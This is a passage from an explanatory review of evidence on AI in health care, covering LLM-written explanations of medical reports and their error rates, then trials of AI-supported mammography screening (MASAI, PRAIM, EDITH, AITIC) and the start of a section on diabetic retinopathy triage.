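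The 98% score doesn't show that the app improved understanding, because every participant saw both versions and no group answered the questions from the original note alone. Two-thirds of the participants had a university-level education. GPT-4o had also written the original notes, and no independent clinician checked that they were realistic, so the results may not carry over to a real doctor's hurried, abbreviated notes.

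Readers' ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for a comprehension test. In the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined, readers rated their understanding at 2.16 out of 5 for original reports and 4.04 for rewritten ones. Gains on comprehension tests have been smaller and less consistent.

The best evidence of a real gain in understanding comes from a hospital in Mainz, Germany. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 576 people without medical training to read one of five documents, either in the original or as simplified by ChatGPT, and gave both groups the same multiple-choice questions. For the MRI report, readers of the simplified text answered 80.3% correctly, compared with 53.7% for readers of the original. The simplified texts were a favourable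 sample, though, because the investigators had first confirmed that each one contained all the relevant content.

Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, found a much smaller benefit. They showed 803 people online a brain scan report or a version simplified by ChatGPT. The average score was 5.78 out of 7 with the simplified version and 5.61 with the original, and anxiety was almost the same in both groups. About four in five participants had a degree, and readers of the original already got 80% of the answers right, so there was little room for improvement. Simplification probably helps most when the document is hard and the reader has little medical knowledge. In both trials, though, participants read about somebody else, and a patient frightened by their own report may take in less.

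### How often the explanations are wrong

Alabed and colleagues estimated that 7.2% of rewritten reports contain an error and 0.9% contain a clinically significant one. The second figure comes from only two studies. If it holds, a hospital that sends 100,000 explanations a year would send about 900 that could mislead patients about what they have or how serious it is. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which newer models have surpassed.

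Anand, Ghersin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o rewrite 250 consecutive MRI reports on anal fistulas, abnormal tunnels between the bowel and the skin. Clinicians found that 15.2% of the summaries departed from the original and that 11.6% contained hallucinations, or content the LLM had made up. The hallucinations typically put the fistula in the wrong position. Other summaries left out hernias or pelvic lumps, or referred to active Crohn's disease in patients whose fistulas had a different cause.

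The clinicians judged 2.4% of the summaries mildly harmful and none worse. But they reasoned that standard practice would require a clinician to verify a summary before any decision about care. The harm rating therefore applies to GPT-4o summaries that a clinician checks, and a patient who reads one alone doesn't have that protection.

Garg and colleagues audited their tool's explanations of 100 CT reports on patients with bowel cancer, which it had written using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rated 97% of the explanations accurate and found that none left out a finding that needed action. However, 39% left out minor findings, such as kidney cysts and incidental spots on the lung, which the developers had partly intended to keep the text readable. Two of the three inaccurate explanations contained more worrying errors. In one, the LLM mistook thickening after surgery for a return of the cancer, and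 in the other it took a thickened bladder wall as a sign that the cancer was progressing.

Error rates from different audits are hard to compare because they depend on what the auditors count. For example, at least 39% of these explanations left out a finding, but none left out a finding that needed action.

### How a paraphrase can lose an instruction

Suppose that the woman with the six-week cough has a CT scan, and the radiologist writes:

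> 9 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe, indeterminate. Recommend repeat CT in three months to assess for growth.

An LLM might turn this into:

> The scan showed a spot about the size of a pea in the upper part of your right lung. Spots like this are common, and most turn out to be harmless. Your doctor may want to check it again.

This invented paraphrase reads well but has two errors. The radiologist wanted a scan in three months, but in the paraphrase the doctor only "may want" one at some point. The paraphrase also turns "indeterminate" into a reassurance. A reviewer who checked only the anatomy and the findings would pass it, because it gives the finding, the size and the side correctly, and what it adds about lung nodules is true in general.

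The loss matters because clinics often lose track of such instructions themselves. *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (2025) cites earlier research in which about a fifth of radiology reports recommended follow-up and over a third of those recommendations were never carried out. Sometimes nobody had told the patient. A patient who has read "three months" can phone the clinic when no appointment arrives. The paraphrase gives the patient no date and less reason to worry. The risk is low if the clinic has already booked the scan, and much higher if the follow-up depends on the patient remembering it.

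An explanation can include every instruction and still make a serious condition seem less serious. Lamb asked 15 reviewers, including medical writers, doctors and a pharmacist, to check ten of Patiently AI's explanations. They raised a safety concern in 12.7% of their 150 ratings, most often because the text could have this effect. Nine of the ten explanations raised a concern from at least one reviewer. Five reviewers, the most for any explanation, raised concerns about one that described a patient's falls to a carer in the reassuring tone. The app's users choose the tone, and may ask for reassurance before they know whether the news is good.

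### Plausible reasons and actual reasons

Patients want to know why their clinician made a decision, and the reason is often missing from the notes. Suppose a doctor replaces amoxicillin with doxycycline because the patient has just mentioned having a bad reaction to penicillin as a child. The doctor is in a hurry and records only the new prescription. An LLM asked to explain the change might write that doxycycline works against some bacteria that amoxicillin doesn't. That is true and could have been the reason, but it wasn't. The patient thinks the change was about bacteria, and may not mention the reaction the next time a doctor offers penicillin.

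LLMs do add reasons of this kind. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tested LLMs under conditions designed to provoke mistakes. The leading commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had low hallucination rates. But most hallucinations were follow-up advice, statements of confidence or supporting reasoning, and few were invented diseases or body parts. It also found that a summary can keep the facts but change how certain they sound.

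The audits by Anand and Garg compared each explanation with the written report. This can reveal reasons that aren't in the report, but only the clinician knows whether those reasons influenced the decision. It is therefore unknown how often explanations give reasons the clinician didn't have.

An explanation can also contradict the clinician. When GPT-4o mentions active Crohn's disease that the radiologist didn't report, the patient has in effect received a second opinion from software, based only on a written report. *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* similarly notes that ChatGPT couldn't give individual treatment advice because it had no access to the patient's history, symptoms or examination.

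Sometimes the LLM will be right and the clinician wrong. For example, it might detect that a new drug conflicts with an allergy in the patient's notes. That is a good reason to alert the clinician, as AI Consult does, before the patient gets any explanation. A patient who learns of the conflict from a summary has to decide alone whether to take the drug.

### Comparing the safeguards

Of the usual safeguards, only clinician sign-off can catch a wrong reason for a decision, and only if the person signing made the decision. A radiologist can confirm that the text matches the report but may not know why the general practitioner chose a particular treatment. The main obstacle to sign-off is time. Alabed and colleagues think the extra work could make review impractical in most radiology settings. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly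 always needed to edit AI-drafted replies to patients, and that the drafts didn't consistently save time.

Displaying the explanation beside the original takes much less work. The woman with the nodule could find "three months" in the radiologist's text even if she didn't understand "indeterminate". *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* (Horr, Walther and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the original remain the authoritative document. But this safeguard helps least when patients can't follow the original at all, and they most need the explanation. It also can't correct a wrong reason in the explanation if the clinician never wrote down the real one.

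Limiting what the tool may add would prevent some of these errors, but it would also withhold advice that patients like to have about what to do next. In Anand and colleagues' study, 82% said that a clear action plan would be very or extremely useful. The investigators had told GPT-4o to provide tailored recommendations, but if the radiologist hasn't recommended anything, the LLM can do this only by supplying its own advice.

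A safer design would copy any follow-up instruction word for word into a separate box. If there were none, the box would tell the patient to ask the clinician. This would have kept the three-month scan visible to the patient even if the paraphrase omitted or changed it. Instructions to the LLM aren't enough, since Garg and colleagues' tool misread two reports despite its rules. *Adversarial Evaluation* suggests checking for added recommendations and unwarranted explanations, which would catch most of the hallucinations that matter to patients.

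*Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* describes a narrower tool that uses the patient's record to suggest questions for the next visit. For the woman with the nodule, these might be "Who will book my repeat scan?" and "Why are we waiting three months?" Her doctor, rather than the tool, would then give the reasons.

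## The case for a second reader of medical images

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so there is already a place for a second opinion from AI and a procedure for settling disagreements. AI can do one of the two readings, look for cancers the radiologists missed, or pick out the images that need two readers. Supporters expect it to find more cancers and save radiologists time. The evidence is stronger than for consultation or explanation because it includes a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women that also counted the cancers screening missed.

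### Why two people read each mammogram

A radiologist reading screening mammograms may look at hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal, so it is easy to overlook a small cancer. European guidelines recommend double reading to keep sensitivity high, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological Interpretation of Breast Cancer Imaging*, but several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to sustain it easily.

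Suppose each of two readers has 75% sensitivity and wrongly flags 3% of healthy women. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of cancers, so at least one of them flags about 94%. But false alarms nearly double, because at least one reader flags 1 − 0.97 × 0.97 = 5.9% of healthy women.

In a group of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, one reader would flag 45 cancers and about 298 healthy women. Two readers would flag 56 cancers and about 587 healthy women. The second reader would therefore catch 11 more cancers but raise about 289 more false alarms.

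Programmes use arbitration to avoid calling all of these women back. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe how this works in Germany. If either radiologist finds an image suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. About 12% of examinations in the study went to a conference, and about 4% of women were recalled. Arbitration removes many false alarms, but it can also overrule a reader who has spotted a real cancer.

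The 94% figure also depends on the two readers missing cancers independently of each other. Suppose instead that 15% of cancers are too faint for either reader to see. To reach 75% overall, each reader must find about 88% of the rest. Together they then flag only 84% of all cancers, so the second reader adds 9 percentage points instead of 19.

In practice, double reading does worse than either figure. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Such rates usually count interval cancers as misses. These are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, and some were invisible or not yet present at the time of the mammogram.

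AI could therefore be most useful as a second reader if it makes different mistakes from a radiologist. There is some evidence that it does. Eisemann and colleagues cite studies in which AI detected 20% to 40% of the interval cancers that experts could see on the earlier mammogram in hindsight. But AI may learn to miss some of the same things radiologists miss, because developers train it partly on radiologists' reports and markings. Training it on biopsy results and later screening rounds as well helps correct this, because the original readers didn't have that information.

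### Four ways to combine AI with human readers

| Arrangement | Radiologists who read each image | Who can still catch a cancer that the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one of the two readers | One | The remaining radiologist |
| AI is a third reader | Two | Either radiologist |
| AI alerts a radiologist who has called an image normal | Two | Either radiologist |
| AI decides whether one or two radiologists read | One for most images, two for those with a high risk score | For most images, one radiologist, who may know that the AI rated the risk as low |

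Only the first and last arrangements save a large number of readings. An AI third reader adds work because it sends extra cases to arbitration. An alert after a normal reading also takes time, but it comes only when the radiologist and the AI disagree.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study published in 2023, tested the first two arrangements on the same women. Two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, and an image with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This let the investigators work out what AI and one radiologist would have found. According to Eisemann and colleagues, that pair detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, told AuntMinnie (*Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*) that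 AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads" in screening. The result supports replacing one of the two readers, though the gain in detection was small and may have been close to zero.

### Trying one tool in several positions

Before the large trials reported, researchers used simulations to compare reading arrangements. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) applied a commercial AI system to 249,402 past mammograms from Denmark. They calculated what would have happened if the AI had replaced the first reader, the second reader, or both readers for low-risk and high-risk images, and compared each scenario with ordinary double reading and arbitration.

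*Optimising Mammography Screening with AI* reports that sorting gave the best results overall. It also advises programmes to consider the role and experience of the reader they replace. If the first reader is usually more experienced, for example, replacing that reader with AI leaves the less experienced colleague as the only human check.

A simulation with old images has two weaknesses. If the AI flags a woman whom the radiologists cleared, nobody called her back at the time, so researchers often can't tell whether the AI found a cancer or raised a false alarm. The simulation also reuses the radiologists' original decisions, although they might have read the images differently if they had seen the AI's result. Elhakim told RSNA, in *AI as a Second Reader in Mammography*, that prospective studies were crucial for putting the simulated scenarios into practice.

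Denmark's national programme has since reported results from actual use. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other changes in the programme or in the women attending could account for part of the difference.

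### MASAI: a randomised trial in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to AI-supported or ordinary reading. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

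In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. Transpara also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Each examination in both groups was therefore read by at least one radiologist, whereas some proposals would let AI clear some women by itself.

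About 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. The rest went to two, so the average was about 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, or 45% fewer. This agrees with the 44% reduction in workload that the investigators reported. Radiologists may have saved less than 44% of their time, though, because they may look longer at an image that nobody else will check.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the trial's interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. AI-supported reading detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for ordinary reading. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports that detection among all the women in the trial was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase.

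The final analysis covered the trial's main outcome, which was the rate of interval cancers over the two years after screening.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had set the non-inferiority margin at a 20% increase, or a ratio of 1.20. The upper end of the interval was just below that margin, so the trial narrowly met its target.

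For a programme that already uses double reading, this is a strong argument for switching to AI-supported reading. The programme could do a little over half as many readings, find more cancers at screening and be reasonably confident that interval cancers wouldn't rise by a fifth or more. In countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, such as the United States, there is no second reading to remove, and MASAI didn't compare AI with single reading.

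The trial also had a limited setting, with women from four sites in Sweden. Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that it used one make of mammography machine, one AI program (Transpara 1.7.0) and one round of screening, and had no data on race or ethnicity. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. A less experienced radiologist reading alone might miss more of what Transpara misses. One round of screening is too short to show whether radiologists gradually lose skill when they work with AI.

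### Why the 12% reduction isn't established

A ratio of 0.88 means 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish any reduction. Many reports, including Science Media Centre Spain's summary, still credited AI with a reduction, and *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer* (Hall, 2026) referred to "significant decreases".

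The figure is uncertain because it rests on a difference of about 11 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women. The published rates imply about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials (the published p-value is 0.41).

Gommers and colleagues were more cautious than the headline writers, saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority" and that the results suggest a potential benefit. By a standard calculation, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% reduction from a rate of 1.76 per 1,000.

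The types of interval cancer are also somewhat encouraging. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89), fewer larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), and fewer of the generally more aggressive types (43 against 59). One woman's cancer can belong to all three categories, so these are not three independent pieces of evidence. Chance could explain even the largest difference, the one in aggressive types. AI may well reduce interval cancers, but MASAI shows only that it is unlikely to increase them by much.

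### How sensitivity can rise without fewer missed cancers

The improvement in sensitivity is better established (p = 0.031). It may seem odd that a trial can show higher sensitivity but not fewer interval cancers. The explanation is that nobody knows how many women had cancer on the day of the screen, so investigators estimate sensitivity from the cancers that come to light:

sensitivity = cancers detected at screening ÷ (cancers detected at screening + interval cancers)

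Sensitivity is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, with AI and 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76), or about 74%, without it. If AI-supported reading had detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 but prevented no interval cancers, leaving their rate at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from detecting more cancers at screening.

Doctors diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group, either at the screen or in the following two years. Random assignment should have put nearly the same number of women with cancer in each group. Some of the extra 1.2 per 1,000 are probably cancers that doctors would have found later in the control group, at the next screen or after symptoms appeared. Others may be cancers that would never have caused trouble.

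### PRAIM: AI in routine use in Germany

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger and closer to routine practice. It included 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The sites used mammography machines from five manufacturers, and 119 radiologists took part. Both readings remained, and radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with an AI system from the Berlin company Vara.

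The AI tagged more than half of all examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also acted as a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these examinations without help. If the radiologist called one normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert.

This order preserves the radiologist's first impression and limits interruptions. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group and accepted it in 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. They are probably right about most of them, but a second radiologist working without the AI viewer might have flagged some. The radiologists also found 20 cancers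 in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, so the extra detections didn't come from calling back more women.

### The bias from letting radiologists choose

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" tags before deciding which viewer to use. Some read the tagged examinations quickly in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer initially could not enlarge all four images at once, and because a suspicious case was easier to discuss when everyone had marked it in the same software.

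As a result, the AI group received more than its share of easy cases. According to the published counts, at least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 59% of the examinations tagged as normal and 53% of the others. This difference matters because nearly all cancers were in the examinations not tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that a similar gap, 66.8% versus 61.7%, could produce a 13.6% difference in detection even if AI had no effect.

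The bias made AI look worse than it was, because the AI group contained fewer cancers to find. The investigators corrected for this by comparing examinations that had the same kind of AI tag and the same set of readers. They gave most weight to cases that could easily have ended up in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
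| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction increased the gain in detection and removed what had looked like a clear rise in recalls. One likely reason is that the radiologists who used AI most often also tended to recall more women. The adjusted figures are more believable than the raw ones, but both main findings depend heavily on the statistical model.

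The model also might not correct for all of the bias, because it distinguished only between examinations that the AI tagged as normal and all others. If radiologists moved the most worrying examinations in the second group to their usual software, some of the imbalance would remain. Eisemann and colleagues reply that the result held under several other methods, and that a test with a "placebo" in place of the AI showed almost no effect (0.8%), as it should. These checks make a large remaining bias less likely, though random assignment would have made them unnecessary. Vara also funded the study and helped design it, and three of the investigators work there.

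PRAIM and MASAI are more convincing together than separately because MASAI was randomised but tested one program at four sites, while PRAIM wasn't randomised but covered many more radiologists and machines. Both found at least one additional cancer per 1,000 women. In March 2026, Pickover reported in *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload by third* that a tool called MIA also increased detection in the UK, by 10.4%.

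### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Overdiagnosis means detecting a disease that would never have harmed the person. A woman with an overdiagnosed breast cancer may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without benefit. Doctors can't tell which women these are, because they treat nearly everyone they diagnose and never see what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can estimate the number only by comparing groups over many years.

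Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, is the type of breast cancer most prone to overdiagnosis. Some cases become invasive and others never do. In PRAIM, AI-supported reading detected 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without AI. It detected 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.8 without AI, a difference that chance could explain. DCIS therefore made up more than half of the additional cancers.

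Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that some of these cases might otherwise have been found as invasive cancers, either between screens or at the next one. They say two to three years of follow-up will help to show how many. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the AI's alerts, and the women concerned had no immediate follow-up, so their later outcomes could be especially informative. If many turn out to have cancer within a few years, the AI was detecting disease that mattered, but if few do, the radiologists were probably right to reject most of the alerts.

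The evidence from MASAI is more favourable. Most of its additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Screening is meant to find such cancers, but some cancers of this kind grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, particularly in older women. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper therefore goes too far in taking them as a sign of real benefit "rather than overdiagnosis". A fall in cancers at the AI group's next screen would be stronger evidence, because a cancer found early can't be found again later. If the additional cancers were overdiagnosed, there would be no such fall.

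### Why there are no data on deaths

Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths, and none of these studies measured whether AI does so. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, so a method that reduces them will probably save lives.

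Her argument is reasonable, and there may be no practical alternative. NHS England says in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that the UK programme carries out about 2.1 million screenings a year and prevents around 1,300 deaths. That is about one death prevented for every 1,600 screenings. If AI made screening 10% more effective at preventing deaths, which would be a considerable improvement, it would prevent one more death for every 16,000 screenings. A trial the size of MASAI could not detect this difference, because it would amount to about three women in the AI group, whose deaths would have been spread over many years.

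But the MASAI trial didn't establish a reduction in interval cancers, the surrogate for deaths, so it doesn't give good reason to expect fewer deaths. The trial offers some assurance, though, that deaths are unlikely to rise much if a programme replaces most of its second readings with AI.

### EDITH: a three-way trial in the UK

A larger trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), has just begun. NHS England announced in November 2026 that the first women had been invited to take part at Cambridge University Hospitals. The trial will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* had reported that it would start in April with five AI systems, but it started later and now has four.

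The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes three arms:

- In the control arm, two human experts read each mammogram without AI.
- In the second-reader arm, one expert reads the mammogram first, and the AI then looks for cancers that the expert may have missed.
- In the triage arm, the AI rates the likelihood of cancer first. One expert reads the image if the likelihood is low and two if it is high, and all of them can see the AI's result. Images with a very high score always go to arbitration.

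In every arm, human experts settle disagreements about whether to recall a woman. The investigators randomise whole clinic days, so everyone screened at a centre on a given day is in the same arm, and radiologists can't choose the easy cases for AI, as some did in PRAIM. Women can opt out and have two experts read their images without AI. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) warns that AI may lead to more recalls, and so to more anxiety and further tests for women who turn out to be healthy.

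EDITH should be able to show whether each arrangement finds more cancers than two human readers do in the UK. The investigators consider one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women worthwhile, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Across the whole UK programme, that would mean about 2,100 more cancers detected and at most 4,200 more women recalled each year. EDITH will also record costs and compare results by ethnicity and breast density, which will help show whether MASAI's results hold for a more varied population.

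The trial may not settle which of the two AI arrangements is better, because its main analysis compares each with the control arm and not with the other. The four AI systems will also be hard to rank, since each centre uses only one and centres differ in many other ways. The investigators therefore plan a separate study that runs the systems on the trial's stored mammograms. This will compare the accuracy of the software, but not how well radiologists work with it.

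EDITH also has a better chance than MASAI of showing whether AI reduces interval cancers. With about 220,000 women in each arm, it could reliably detect a fall of roughly a fifth if interval cancers were as common as in Sweden. That estimate makes no allowance for randomising by clinic day. UK women are screened every three years, compared with about every two in Sweden, so more interval cancers should appear and the trial might detect a somewhat smaller fall. A 12% reduction could still be too small to confirm.

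The investigators will first analyse detection and recall. They will count interval cancers only after the women have had another round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. If recruitment lasts until late 2029, as NHS England expects, that count will come in late 2032 at the earliest. The UK may therefore have to decide whether to adopt AI when it knows how many more cancers the software finds, but not yet how many fewer are diagnosed between screens.

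## The case for letting AI clear or refer people in screening

In MASAI at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, and the same will be true in EDITH. A screening service could go further and act on the AI's result without a clinician reviewing the case. The main argument for this is that services spend most of their reading time on healthy people. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that in a trial in Córdoba, Spain, radiologists using ordinary double reading needed 62,602 readings to detect 198 breast cancers, or about 316 per cancer. With fewer normal images to read, radiologists could spend more time on women who have found a lump or need a biopsy.

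Eye care often has too few specialists to read the images. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that about 537 million adults had diabetes in 2021, three-quarters of them in low- and middle-income countries. Everyone with diabetes needs regular eye checks, but only about 23% have retinopathy.

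### Clearing people and referring them

A screening service can let an AI tool clear people, which means telling them they need nothing more until the next round. It can also let the tool refer people, which means sending them to a clinician or for another test. A service can allow either one without the other.

If the tool wrongly refers a healthy person, a clinician examines that person and usually finds the mistake. The person may still have worried for weeks and perhaps had a biopsy, and the appointment could have gone to someone ill. If the tool wrongly clears an ill person, nobody looks again until symptoms appear or the next screen is due.

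Wrong referrals are also much easier to count than missed cases. The service learns the diagnosis of everyone who attends after a referral, so it soon notices if too many of them are healthy. It doesn't find out whether the people it cleared have the disease unless it follows them up. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that autonomous eye screening gains speed and access "at the cost of any continual feedback signal". A tool could therefore miss more and more disease while its referral figures looked normal.

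### AITIC: leaving low-risk mammograms unread

The AITIC trial in Córdoba tested letting AI clear women in breast screening. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammography and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The trial excluded women with breast implants or symptoms of cancer, according to its entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

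Transpara 1.7, the program used in MASAI, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, a score of 1 to 7 counted as normal and no radiologist read the images. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 8 to 10, with help from the AI. For comparison, two radiologists also read every examination without AI.

| Outcome | Double reading without AI | AI clears low-risk examinations |
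|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and detected 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), but it recalled 14.8% more women (9.0% to 20.6%). The investigators had set a non-inferiority margin of 5%, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test on recalls, although Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it passed. With the AI strategy, radiologists would recall about 220 more women to find 30 more cancers.

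These averages combine different results for two types of imaging. With digital mammography, the AI strategy detected 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall rates changed little. The AI strategy also found 35% more carcinomas in situ but only 10% more invasive cancers, so the concern about overdiagnosis applies here too.

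### What clearing cost

No cancers can be detected in images left unread, so all of the extra detection came from the AI-supported reading of the other images. Of the 252 cancers found by either strategy, 174 were found by both, 54 only by the AI strategy, and 24 only by ordinary double reading. Transpara had cleared the images in 11 of those 24 cases. In the other 13, radiologists had read the images with AI support and not recalled the woman.

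ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares the 11 missed cancers with the 54 that only the AI strategy found in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). This makes clearing look better than it was, because a programme could use the AI-supported reading without clearing anyone. Clearing by itself missed 11 known cancers and saved 39,834 readings. A comparison of the whole strategies should use 24 and 54.

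A programme could instead have one radiologist read the low-risk images. In ordinary double reading, only one of the two radiologists spotted the cancer in 10 of the 11 cases, so a single reader would probably have caught about six. That would take 19,917 readings, or about 3,300 per cancer, roughly ten times the usual number. The programme would still do 32% fewer readings than under double reading. Whether finding those six cancers justifies the work depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time. The case for letting AI clear images is strongest where women with symptoms are waiting for the same radiologists.

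### What the paired design leaves unknown

AITIC had a paired design, in which investigators apply both strategies to the same examinations, so both are tested on the same cancers. With separate groups, one group could have had more women with cancer by chance, which could easily have hidden a difference of 30 cancers.

But a paired trial can't compare the two strategies' interval cancer rates. If either strategy found a cancer, doctors could treat it, so it would not appear later as an interval cancer. Both strategies had missed any interval cancer that did appear, so it counts equally against both. AITIC therefore has no equivalent of MASAI's main outcome.

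The number of cancers that both strategies missed could be substantial. Suppose that ordinary double reading in Córdoba found 70% of cancers, about the rate that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites for Germany. The 198 cancers it found would then be 70% of about 283. The two strategies together found 252, so both would have missed about 31. Some of these could have been among the 19,917 cleared examinations, in addition to the 11 known ones. (The true number may be smaller, partly because Córdoba recalls a woman if either radiologist wants to.)

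The lack of arbitration may also have affected the recall result. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that Córdoba has no consensus meeting to overrule a reader who wants to recall a woman. A programme with arbitration might have had a smaller rise in recalls, though it could also have missed some of the extra cancers.

None of the women in AITIC depended on the software, because two radiologists also read every examination it cleared. This was the right way to run a first trial, but it means AITIC only estimates what would happen if a programme left those images unread. ScreenPoint Medical says that neither its FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers this use, and Elías-Cabot and colleagues called for studies of the legal and safety questions.

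The German PRAIM study offers some further reassurance. Radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations tagged as normal, or fewer than one in 6,000, compared with about one in 1,800 in AITIC. However, Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists spent less time on these examinations, so they may have missed some cancers.

### Diabetic retinopathy: clearing and referring in primary care

Some clinics already let AI clear and refer people with diabetes. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* describes a US programme in which staff photographed two areas of the retina with a Topcon NW400 camera, without using drops to widen the pupil. IDx-DR, software now sold as LumineticsCore, then assessed the images. It refers patients with more than mild retinopathy, and those with a negative result are cleared for 12 months.

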